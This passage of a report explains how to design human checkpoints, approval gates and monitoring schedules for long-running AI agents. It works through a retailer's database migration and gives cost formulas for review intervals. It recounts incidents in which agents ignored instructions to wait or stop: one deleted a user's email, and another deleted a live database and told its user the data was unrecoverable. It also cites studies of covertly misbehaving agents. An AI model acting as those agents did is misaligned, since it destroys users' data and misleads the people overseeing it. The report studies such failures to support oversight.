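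The requirement to stop draws on Jarmak's account of what should happen when software flags a case for human attention. Jarmak argues that a flag is only a notification unless it comes with a named person to decide, the evidence, the available verdicts, the work on hold and the event that will restart it. Sterz and colleagues, however, count reversing a faulty decision as oversight, so on their account a person could oversee an agent that never stopped. That may be enough when the agent's work is easy to undo. But if the agent starts rewriting programs from an incomplete list on Monday night, an engineer who spots the omission the next morning must also work out which of the night's changes depended on it.

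The second condition is what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The person should understand what the agent is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve, though their knowledge needn't be perfect. Jarmak adds that the person must be able to inspect the evidence before the action takes effect. On Monday evening, the engineer needs the agent's list of programs and a way to compare it with what the retailer actually runs. A message that the agent has checked all 142 programs on its list would not help, because the refunds program is not on the list.

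Advice differs on how much to show reviewers. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends short, clear requests that explain the risk instead of long logs. Jarmak warns that a tidy summary can hide the evidence that would prove the work wrong, and wants reviewers to be able to see whatever it omits. The engineer could follow both recommendations with a one-page request that links to the full list and the searches that produced it.

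This report adds time and competence as a separate condition for practical reasons. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition because a competent person knows what to do and can do it, which they think the other conditions already cover. They say time pressure can weaken both a person's knowledge and their power to act. The retailer can't easily observe whether a reviewer has understood the list, but it can check beforehand who will be on duty and how many other requests they will face. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write code without the engineering knowledge to judge whether it is robust. A network engineer covering the evening shift might be highly skilled and still not know that the refunds program exists.

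The fourth condition comes from causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. An unattractive option can still be real, so the engineer has a choice even if refusing the switch to the new database would delay the launch by a day. Jarmak found less obvious failures in a self-built approval queue. When components were missing, scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for a person, and because checks were weak, the command that ran might not match the one the person had reviewed. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

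This condition also affects who can fairly be blamed. In a drone crash experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than overseers with a meaningful choice. An engineer whose refusal could not have stopped the deletion should not have to answer for it just because their name is on the form.

The fifth condition extends two narrower pieces of advice. Jarmak treats default acceptance as a sign that acquiescence has replaced judgement, and IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. The main objection to the condition is that waiting can be dangerous. If the agent has switched half of the website to the new database, leaving it that way overnight may be worse than finishing the switch or reversing it. The retailer can choose a safe fallback in advance,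 such as returning the website to the old database. It may also have good reason to let the agent continue after an hour without an answer, but that would not be a human checkpoint, because no person made the decision.

Fitting intentions are not on the list because nobody can reliably check them when setting up a stop, but they still matter. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duty to correct unfair recommendations may conflict with the duty to select only the strongest candidates. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing by Wednesday would face a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent ineffective oversight by people with conflicting interests, though making the work more motivating might encourage better intentions. The retailer should consider intentions when choosing the reviewer,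 and accept that a checkpoint can meet all five conditions and still have a bad reviewer.

The evidence behind the conditions is mostly conceptual. Sterz and colleagues did not test their framework, and Jarmak rates the support for human gates as directional, meaning it points one way but isn't conclusive. Jarmak also cites a 2022 study by Green, which compared 41 government policies on oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. The conditions can be used to identify a sham review, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a reviewer will find problems.

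Some criteria for a human checkpoint can be tested more precisely than others. An engineer can find out whether the agent stops, whether a refusal blocks the command and what happens when nobody answers. Whether a person sees enough, or has enough time, depends on the stakes. A glance that is enough for a changed font may be far too little for a deleted database. Sterz and colleagues accept this vagueness because they regard effectiveness as a matter of degree.

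### Eleven arrangements in the migration

The table applies the conditions to plan approval, action gates, timed checkpoints, milestone reviews (due when the agent finishes a stage) and reviews of finished work. The last six rows are more doubtful cases. A "yes" in the table applies only if the reviewer is competent and has enough time.

| Arrangement | In the migration | Human checkpoint? | Reason |
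|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The engineer edits and accepts the plan before the agent starts | Yes, for the decision to start | The agent waits for an answer, but has not yet listed the programs |
| Action gate | The agent stops before deleting the old database and shows which programs still write to it | Yes | The engineer can keep the database by refusing |
| Timed checkpoint | The agent stops at six until the engineer has checked the day's work | Yes | No further work starts without a decision; automatic renewal at six would change this to no |
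| Milestone review | The agent stops after listing the programs | Yes | The engineer can correct the list before any other work depends on it |
| Review of finished work | The engineer reads a report on Thursday | No | The old database has gone, so refusing changes nothing |
| Notification with an undo button | The agent reports each rewritten program and carries on | No | The agent does not stop, and silence lets the work stand |
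| Dashboard nobody must open | A web page shows progress throughout the run | No | The run can finish without anyone looking |
| Approval of a batch | The engineer approves 40 rewritten programs together | Sometimes | It depends on whether the engineer can judge the programs together and reject one of them |
| Blanket permission in advance | On Monday the engineer allows all database commands | No | The later deletion goes ahead without anyone seeing it first |
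| Second AI model as reviewer | Another model approves the deletion | No | No person decides |
| Agent that asks only when unsure | The agent asks about date formats but not about refunds | Yes, each time it stops to ask | Nobody can count on it to stop where it has missed a problem |

Plan approval on Monday morning cannot include a check of the complete list of programs, because the agent finds them later by reading the retailer's code. IMDA suggests that people may do better to edit a plan than simply accept or reject it, so the engineer could add a milestone review for when the list is ready. The harness should detect that milestone from something it can verify, such as a saved list, because an agent that decides for itself when it has reached a milestone could postpone the stop indefinitely.

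A review of finished work can be a real checkpoint if the work has not yet taken effect. On Jarmak's website, agents submit every change as a proposed edit and cannot publish a page or write to the live database. The person who reviews the edit decides whether it goes live. If the retailer's agent did the whole migration on a copy and left the old database untouched, the engineer could review the migration on Thursday and still reject it.

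An action gate needs both a person and software. Jarmak distinguishes mechanical gates, which block an action until a condition holds, from attentional gates, which put evidence before a person and require a decision. A program that checks for a valid digital signature is a mechanical gate, and it isn't a human checkpoint just because a person wrote its rule. An instruction to the agent to ask before deleting anything does involve a person, but the agent might forget it. For the deletion, the retailer needs an engineer to decide and a software lock that blocks it until they do.

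If the undo button lets the engineer restore a rewritten file with one click, stopping for approval may waste more time than it saves, so the retailer might reasonably choose notifications instead for all of Tuesday's rewriting. The button wouldn't help with emails to customers, which nobody can unsend.

When a person approves changes in a batch, how similar the changes are matters more than how many there are. The engineer could sensibly approve 40 files together if the agent had made the same one-line change to the database address in each, especially if software had confirmed that nothing else had changed. If the agent had instead rewritten the way 40 programs handle dates, one click would cover 40 separate judgements. The engineer would need time to examine each program and a way to send back the bad ones without rejecting the rest.

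Blanket permission varies in scope. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for a whole project. A person decides when first granting the permission but does not review later uses within its scope. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a command resembles a permitted one but contains something suspicious. Under Jarmak's own rules, agents may restart services without asking but need new confirmation for every destructive operation.

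Another of IMDA's cases shows how advance permission can remain close to a checkpoint. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director authorises a payroll agent before each monthly cycle. The authorisation specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes a real decision each month about whether the run may start and within what limits, which amounts to plan approval but not to a review of individual payments.

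Having an agent ask only when it is unsure does not replace a scheduled stop, though it is the most tempting substitute because it interrupts people less. The agent should ask if it finds dates in two formats, but if it has overlooked the refunds program, it has no reason to ask about it.

### Whether an AI reviewer can count

People can reasonably disagree about the second AI model. A reviewing model could block the deletion and might even find the missing program sooner than the engineer. It could search the old database's connection logs in minutes, while the engineer might not think of refunds.

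Some evidence supports giving models a large share of the work. Jarmak reports a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues in which weaker models could help oversee stronger agents. Sending people selected cases also improved detection by about 15% over spreading their attention across every case, with both methods set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. But the agents were misbehaving covertly, not honestly failing to notice a program, and people still handled the selected cases. The result supports using a model to choose what a person reviews more than removing the person.

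One argument against replacing the person with a second model is that both models may make the same mistake. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents, and they argue that verification must compare the actual result with the goal instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. This objection would be weaker if the reviewer had different training and access to independent evidence such as the connection logs.

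The other argument concerns authority. Suppose both models detect that the migration could lose a few old orders and that waiting would delay a sale. Someone still has to decide whether the retailer accepts that risk. Sterz and colleagues define an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions, and few people would say that a reviewing model is responsible in this sense, however well it detects errors.

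The disagreement depends on what a checkpoint is for. If the retailer only wants to catch mistakes, it should compare the engineer and the model on real migrations and use whichever catches more, or both. If it also wants someone with the authority to accept the consequences, a person must decide. In either case, it should call the second model an automated monitor. Otherwise, a team could satisfy a rule requiring human review by adding more software, without anyone openly deciding to drop the requirement.

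### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which lists five abilities that providers must enable as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers should be able to understand and monitor the system, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. Article 26 adds that overseers need competence, training, authority and support.

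The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules would probably cover an agent that screened job applicants, but probably not the retailer's migration.

Even for a high-risk system, the five abilities don't require the agent to stop periodically. They cover much of what a reviewer needs to see and do, but a right to press a stop button doesn't oblige the agent to wait for anyone. A provider might conclude that a particular three-day run needs an evening review to be safe, and that effective oversight therefore requires one. It would have to argue this from the general duty, because none of the five abilities specifies an interval or rules out treating silence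 as consent. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what counts as effective, and they criticise the list for mixing a concrete stop button with much vaguer demands.

IMDA's framework comes closer to the five conditions. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's January announcement of the first version, presents it as guidance for organisations. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May and updated in June, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits users set for themselves. It also recommends that approval requests be understandable, that reviewers have relevant expertise and that requests be denied by default if nobody can be reached.

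In the migration, this advice would clearly support a stop before the deletion. It would support a stop on Monday evening only if the retailer regarded the list of programs as a significant checkpoint. IMDA sets no maximum time between reviews. At one of the levels of human involvement it describes, the agent finishes its task without approval, with a possible audit afterwards. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

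An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 reached a similar view. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on a report that includes ten principles for managing agents, the last on human oversight. The contributors say that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, so they call for structured human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The principle covers approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, so a developer could follow it without a timed checkpoint. The report says major agent platforms are converging on a stricter practice for consequential actions, in which the agent pauses, gives a person structured information and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

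The tenth principle also allows developers to relax approval requirements for agents that have performed reliably. That is sensible if the people who approved the agents' earlier work examined it, but a long record of approvals is not evidence of reliability if the engineers clicked "approve" without looking. A good record at one task also does not show that an agent will be reliable at another. Jarmak points out that hundreds of successful service restarts would not establish that an agent can safely replace passwords.

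Approval rates from small samples are also imprecise. Nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 both give a rate of 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the smaller sample and from about 83% to 94% for the larger. Jarmak cites one practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its requests unchanged, but no measurement supports that threshold. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, however good the agent's record. The retailer's agent would therefore still need approval before deleting the old database, even after a hundred successful migrations.

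## Choosing where checkpoints go and how often they come

Requiring approval before the deletion protects the old database, but by Wednesday the agent has already done two days of work based on Monday's list of programs. The retailer still has to decide what else should make the agent stop and how much work it may do between stops.

### What should trigger a stop

| Trigger | What it can catch in the migration | What it can miss |
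|---|---|---|
| The clock | Slow drift, and omissions that break no rule, such as the refunds program | Anything that does its damage between two stops |
| Steps or spending | An agent that retries a failing test all night | One cheap command that does great harm |
| A finished stage | A bad list of programs, before any rewriting depends on it | Trouble in the middle of a stage, or a stage that never ends |
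| A risky action | The deletion of the old database | Harm that builds up from actions that each look harmless |
| The agent's uncertainty | Dates in two formats | Mistakes the agent is confident about |

Checkpoints set by the clock let people arrange to be there when the agent stops. But an agent may spend four hours waiting for tests and leave almost nothing to review, or rewrite forty programs in one hour. Counting steps follows the work more closely, provided someone decides what counts as a step. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, a 2026 paper on overseeing long runs, describes agents that review their own results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution, not counting idle time or duplicate events. The retailer could count the same way for human checkpoints, with much higher limits.

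"Risky action" also needs a definition. ITmedia (2026), which summarises advice from the research firm Gartner, lists three useful definitions: actions on certain subjects, such as legal matters; attempts to go beyond the agent's permissions; and actions above a set size, such as large payments. Gartner advises requiring approval before an action only where a mistake would do more harm than the delay.

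Gates of this kind work badly when no single action matters much. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply would defeat the agent's purpose, but looking at overall patterns may reveal the harm too late. They propose that the owner write down rules and conditions for escalation before the run, then revise them after inspecting what happened. The migration agent could do similar damage by rounding each of a million prices slightly wrongly. No gate would stop it, but an engineer who compared the totals in the two databases would see the difference.

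### Why an approved plan is not enough

GitLab, which makes software for developers, advises its users to put the main checkpoint on the plan. Once an agent has written the code, its approach and assumptions are built in, and reviewers rarely reverse them. If a migration plan has the agent switch the website over before copying the customers' records, an engineer reviewing the plan can correct the order by moving one line.

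However, as Zhu and Cai point out, a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. The plan might say "copy the customers' records to the new database". If the agent later ran the right command but with the name of the test database in it, the approved plan would not show the error.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared checkpoints on the plan with checkpoints on each action. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. In a currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. No one who was unable to edit the plan got the right result, even if they could review every action. Of those who could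 edit it, 10% to 13% succeeded. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the actions raised success from 6% or less to over 20%, and editing the plan made no difference.

Most people therefore missed the error even when they were looking in the right place. They also damaged good plans. When participants could edit a correct plan for setting an alarm but not the actions that followed, success fell from 95% to 75%. Across all six tasks, no arrangement was significantly better than the others. GPT-3.5 is several generations old and the participants were online workers rather than specialists, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an engineer would do with a current agent. The difference between the two tasks should hold for longer, because it depends on when the mistake occurs.

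### Leaving it to the agent to ask

An agent that asked for help exactly when it needed it would make most scheduled stops unnecessary. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests how close agents come, using coding and database tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Its score combines precision P, the share of the agent's questions that were worth asking, with recall R, the share of the blocking gaps that it asked about:

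ASK-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that uncovers four of five gaps scores 0.89 if it asks four questions but only 0.32 if it asks 20, so asking about everything lowers its score.

No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had when given all the information at the start. Some models were confident in wrong beliefs and never noticed that information was missing. Others noticed their uncertainty but made the error anyway, or asked questions too broad to help. Training on the score improved a fairly small model, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. The results date from April 2026, and newer models may well ask better questions.

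Even a good rule for when to ask for help depends on the agent's estimate of its own chances of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a model that hands its task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. In simulations, the method failed when the first model's confidence was badly calibrated, meaning its stated chances didn't match how often it succeeded. Handing the task to a person would have the same weakness.

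Questions also take up the time of whoever answers them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person who answers their questions. An agent that lacks a fact can search for it or wait in the queue to ask. Once the agent has finished all its other work, the best choice depends on how many searches have failed. In the migration, the agent should read the old configuration files before it asks an engineer which date format they use.

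Some evidence suggests that deployed agents adjust how often they check in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, in which agents checked in more often as tasks became more complex. More frequent check-ins alone don't show that the agents asked about the right things.

### What an early check saves

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a finished task looked wrong, most of them read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers built a model of this process that places checks to minimize the total time. Its inputs are the chance that each step succeeds and the time people take to confirm a result, find an error and wait for the repair.

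They then had 48 people supervise simulated agents through shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, stopping at the points the model chose cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. Most of the gain came from tasks with errors near the start, where the extra checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Four out of five participants preferred having the checks.

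The participants compared the model's schedule only with a check at the end, but Zhou and colleagues also simulated other schedules. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position when every step is about equally reliable. When some steps were much less reliable than others, the model placed more checks among them. However, the model accounted only for time, and none of the agents' mistakes could do lasting harm.

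### Calculating the interval

A simple formula can include the harm. Suppose a review costs c, serious deviations from what the owner wants arise at a rate of r per hour, and each one costs k per hour until someone finds it. The agent works for T hours between reviews. The reviews then cost c/T per hour. A deviation is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so it lasts T/2 hours on average and costs kT/2. The total is

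cost per hour = c/T + rkT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + rk/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval and its cost:

T = √(2c/(rk)), at a cost of √(2crk) per hour

The following inputs are illustrative, not measured. A 15-minute review by an engineer who costs $120 an hour costs c = $30. A serious deviation occurs once every ten hours (r = 0.1), and each costs k = $60 an hour, roughly the cost of the work that someone will have to redo. The best interval between reviews is then about 3.2 hours, and the total cost is about $19 an hour, split evenly between reviews and deviations.

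If a deviation costs $6,000 an hour because it affects live orders, the interval falls to about 19 minutes and the cost rises to about $190 an hour. An engineer who spends 15 minutes reviewing every 19 minutes of work is watching the agent more or less continuously. The retailer would do better to make the work less risky, for example by moving it to a copy.

Nobody will know r or k precisely, but the formula works well even with rough estimates. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total that the formula minimizes by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, an engineer who overestimates the rate of deviations by a factor of four will choose an interval half as long as the best one, which leads to that 25% increase.

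Missed deviations matter more. If a review catches a deviation only half the time, the deviation survives one extra interval on average and lasts 1.5T instead of 0.5T. With the first set of inputs, the best interval falls to about 1.8 hours and the cost rises to about $33 an hour. This assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the problem. An engineer who has never heard of the refunds program will miss the problem at every review, so the retailer would need to bring in someone else or give the engineer different evidence.

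The square root comes from older work on saving a program's state. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) worked out how often a long computation should save its progress in case the machine fails. If a save takes time C and failures come μ apart on average, the best interval is about √(2Cμ). Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006) refined the estimate. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) considers errors that nobody notices at first, which are the nearest match to an agent's deviation. In that case too, the waste is least when the time spent on saving equals the expected time lost to errors. Zhou and colleagues note that reliability engineers have long made similar calculations for inspecting railways, drains and factories.

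*Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) warns that Young's and Daly's formulas hold only when saving and restarting take little time compared with the time between failures. The formula for reviews has a similar limit because it leaves out the hours an agent may wait overnight for a reviewer.

### Adjusting the interval during a run

The formula treats r as constant, although some tasks are much harder for an agent than others. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model, rather than a person, review a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. The agent had first tried all 300 software problems without review. Of the 155 it had failed, it solved about 24% with a review every 3 steps and 14% with one every 15. On the problems it had already solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, so frequent reviews mostly added expense.

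Their own system starts with a review every 5 steps. Each time the reviewing model lets the agent's next action proceed with advice, the interval grows by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20. When the reviewer rejects an action, the interval returns to 5. With this system, a weaker agent than in the first experiment solved 42.3% of the problems, compared with 34% on a fixed schedule of one review every 5 steps. Most of that improvement came from letting the reviewer reject actions. When the researchers added rejection to the fixed schedule, the agent solved 42%. The flexible schedule achieved nearly the same result with about a quarter fewer reviews.

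Wang and colleagues also tested a monitor that intervened only when the agent's actions matched a fixed rule, such as one for detecting loops. It never intervened in 35 of the 152 failed runs. In those 35 runs, the agent had changed the wrong part of the program or made an incorrect or incomplete fix. A regular review might find such mistakes because it doesn't depend on a warning sign.

The retailer could copy the flexible schedule by starting with three hours between reviews, adding an hour after each clean review and going back to three after a bad one. As with approval rates, though, a clean review is informative only if the reviewer actually examined the work.

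### Where the formula fails

The deletion does all its damage at once, so the formula's assumption that finding a deviation sooner reduces the loss doesn't hold for it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the old database still holds records the retailer needs, and that losing them would cost $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000. A review before the deletion that catches half of such cases saves an expected $500 for about $30 of the engineer's time, while a review ten minutes afterwards saves nothing. Jarmak's general rule is to place human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation whenever the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope.

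Some deviations also get more expensive the longer they last, because later work builds on them. Suppose the hourly cost of a deviation starts at zero and rises by g with every hour. A deviation that lasts t hours then costs gt²/2, and the formula becomes

cost per hour = c/T + rgT²/6, which is least at T = ∛(3c/(rg))

With the same review cost and rate, and g = $60, the best interval is about 2.5 hours. Waiting too long is now a more serious mistake, because doubling the interval raises the cost by 67% instead of 25%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the share of actions to review. When errors spread through unreviewed work, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even though the expected harm from a single action is less than the cost of checking it. In the paper's low-stakes example, people should review about a fifth of actions.

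The formula also treats each agent separately. If the retailer runs 100 agents on the same model and a faulty update makes them all misread dates, 100 deviations start together. The average loss per agent may be no higher, but the losses arrive all at once and there are too few reviewers to handle them. Staggering the reviews helps a lot, because with 100 agents on 3.2-hour intervals, someone checks one about every two minutes and should soon find the shared fault. Whoever finds it needs the authority to pause all 100 agents.

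A large project may need shorter intervals even if its agents fail independently. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Checkpointing Workflows à la Young/Daly Is Not Good Enough* that the more computing tasks run together, the more likely it is that at least one will be severely delayed. They consider saving each task more often than Young's formula suggests. The same reasoning applies if the retailer can't launch its new system until the last agent has finished.

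### Reviews at several time scales, and the people to do them

At 3.2-hour intervals, 100 agents need about 32 reviews an hour. At 15 minutes each, that keeps about eight people busy at all times. Covering eight posts day and night takes about 34 people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays or illness. If reviewers catch only half the deviations and the retailer shortens the interval to 1.8 hours, it needs about 14 people at a time.

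At those numbers, reviewers have no spare capacity, so when several agents stop at once, some will have to wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without such a limit, reviewers will probably spend less time on each review, and the checkpoint schedule won't show the change. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes human attention as a finite resource that each approval request depletes.

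The retailer can reduce the load by making different checks at different intervals. Supercomputer operators similarly combine frequent, quick saves for minor failures with rarer, slower saves for severe ones. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing*, found that the overhead is roughly a sum of terms √(2λC), one for each level of save, where λ is the error rate at that level and C is the time each save takes.

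Suppose an engineer can spot most of an agent's deviations in a five-minute look that costs $10, but the rest show up only in a two-hour review that costs $240. The obvious ones arise at a rate of 0.1 per hour of work and the hidden ones at 0.01, and each costs $60 for every hour it goes undetected. If every review had to be the long one, the best interval would be about 8.5 hours, and reviews and undetected deviations would together cost about $56 an hour. A quick look every 1.8 hours and a long review every 28 hours would reduce that total to about $28 an hour. An automated monitor could add a third level that runs continuously and costs very little per check.

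### A schedule for the migration

The formula also helps decide what the agent should do at night. If it goes on rewriting programs unattended from six in the evening until nine the next morning, the expected cost of deviations is $675 with the first set of inputs (0.1 × $60 × 15²/2). Stopping would leave the agent idle for those fifteen hours, so working through the night is worthwhile only if an idle hour costs the retailer more than $45. Alternatively, the agent could spend the night running tests in a private copy, where a mistake wastes little besides some computing time.

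The schedule below follows this approach. It also delays the deletion for a month, because keeping the old database costs little and the monthly accounts may reveal a forgotten program that still uses it.

| When the agent stops | Trigger | What the engineer checks | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Plan approval | The order of the stages, the agent's access and the way back if the switch fails | 30 minutes |
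| Monday, once the list of programs is saved | Finished stage | The list against the old database's connection logs, with help from finance and customer service | 2 hours |
| Tuesday, 12:00, 15:00 and 18:00 | Clock | The rewritten programs and failed tests since the last stop | 15 minutes each |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | Clock | The results of the overnight tests | 15 minutes |
| Wednesday, before the website switches | Action gate | Totals and a sample of orders and refunds in both databases | 30 minutes |
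| Wednesday, about every 20 minutes for two hours after the switch | Clock | Live orders, payments and refunds | 2 hours |
| A month later, before the deletion | Action gate | Whether anything has used the old database since the switch | 30 minutes |

The total is six and a half hours, or $780 at the engineer's rate, and nearly a third of that time is spent reviewing Monday's list. That review comes early, when mistakes take little work to correct, and includes the people most likely to know about refunds. If the agent finishes the list after everyone has gone home, the rewriting has to wait until morning, but the agent could spend the night preparing the new, empty database. Jarmak warns that stopping everything over one unresolved case can hold up unrelated low-risk work.

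Other stops can come at any time. The harness should pause the run if computing costs pass an agreed limit, if the agent tries to access something without permission, or if the automated monitor raises an alarm. The agent can also stop to ask a question.

The engineers should write down what each review finds, because they chose r = 0.1 without any data. At that rate, Tuesday's nine hours should produce about one serious deviation. If the first two reviews find four, the engineers should halve the interval for the rest of the day and delay the switch until they know why there were so many.

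## Building the stop and testing that it holds

The retailer now has a schedule of stops, but the agent will keep to it only if something makes it stop. The engineers can put an instruction in the agent's prompt, rely on behaviour the developer trained into the model, have the harness pause the run, or grant permissions and budgets that expire. These methods fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to use more than one.

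### Four places to put a stop

A stop can be a one-line instruction in the prompt, such as "stop at six and wait for my reply". Instructions can also express rules that are hard to program, such as "ask before you do anything a customer would notice". But an instruction is the weakest kind of stop because nothing outside the model enforces it. It works only if the model still has the text, interprets it as the engineer meant it and puts it ahead of finishing the job. OpenAI's long-horizon model got worse at remembering instructions as its runs went on. Jarmak discusses an incident in which a single failure could reach both a database and its backups, and observes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

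A trained habit of stopping doesn't depend on how one run's instructions are worded, and summarising the run's context can't delete it. Microsoft AI hopes to instil such habits with its Code, whose rule on failing a task aims to prevent events like the Hugging Face hack, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. However, the habit only works if the model recognises when a situation calls for a stop. The retailer can't confirm the habit by inspecting the model, so it has to test for it, and test again whenever the developer releases a new version.

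A pause in the harness works even if the model has forgotten the rule. The model can't delete a file by itself. It has to send a command to the harness, which can hold the command until a person answers. This works only if every command goes through the harness and the pause survives a crash. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers building agents on the company's cloud platform, warns that a timer in a program's memory disappears when the platform restarts the agent. A schedule saved in the agent's database survives. If the retailer kept its six o'clock stop in memory and the machine restarted at four, the agent could resume work with no stop scheduled.

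Permissions that expire put the stop in the systems the agent acts on. The new database could accept the agent's password only until 18:15, and the cloud provider could refuse to start more machines once the agent has spent $500. The agent then loses its access even if everyone forgets about it. This depends on the engineers granting narrow access and on the agent having no longer-lasting password. A password that expires during a copy may leave a table half copied, so the harness should begin an orderly stop a little before the permission ends.

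### An inbox and a database

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, reported that an agent had started deleting her email without asking (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

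*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She believes her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary dropped her instruction. That is plausible, but she wasn't certain of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files and might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

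Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. In Yue's screenshot, the agent was targeting messages from before 15 February that weren't on a list to keep, so "entire" may be too strong.

Her request needed only permission to read mail. If the agent's password hadn't also allowed it to delete mail, it could have lost the instruction without doing any harm.

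In a similar case in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software development. He wrote on X that he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing without his permission, but that it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he couldn't get the data back, but he tried Replit's rollback anyway and recovered it.

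Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The public record, mostly Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, doesn't establish why the agent acted. The agent said it had panicked, but this is poor evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. Separating the databases is a remedy whatever the cause, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it.

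### A stop on Tuesday at six

By Tuesday evening, the migration agent has rewritten 90 of its programs and is halfway through another. A good stop has five stages.

1. **Reach a safe state.** At ten to six the harness stops giving out new work. The agent finishes the current program or discards the half-made change. The engineers decide beforehand which closing actions it may take and allow ten minutes for them, because an agent could otherwise keep working for hours in the name of tidying up.

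2. **Save progress.** The harness records which programs are done, which tests failed and what the agent meant to do next. It also saves the engineers' original instructions word for word. All of this goes into storage that survives a restart, outside the model's context window.

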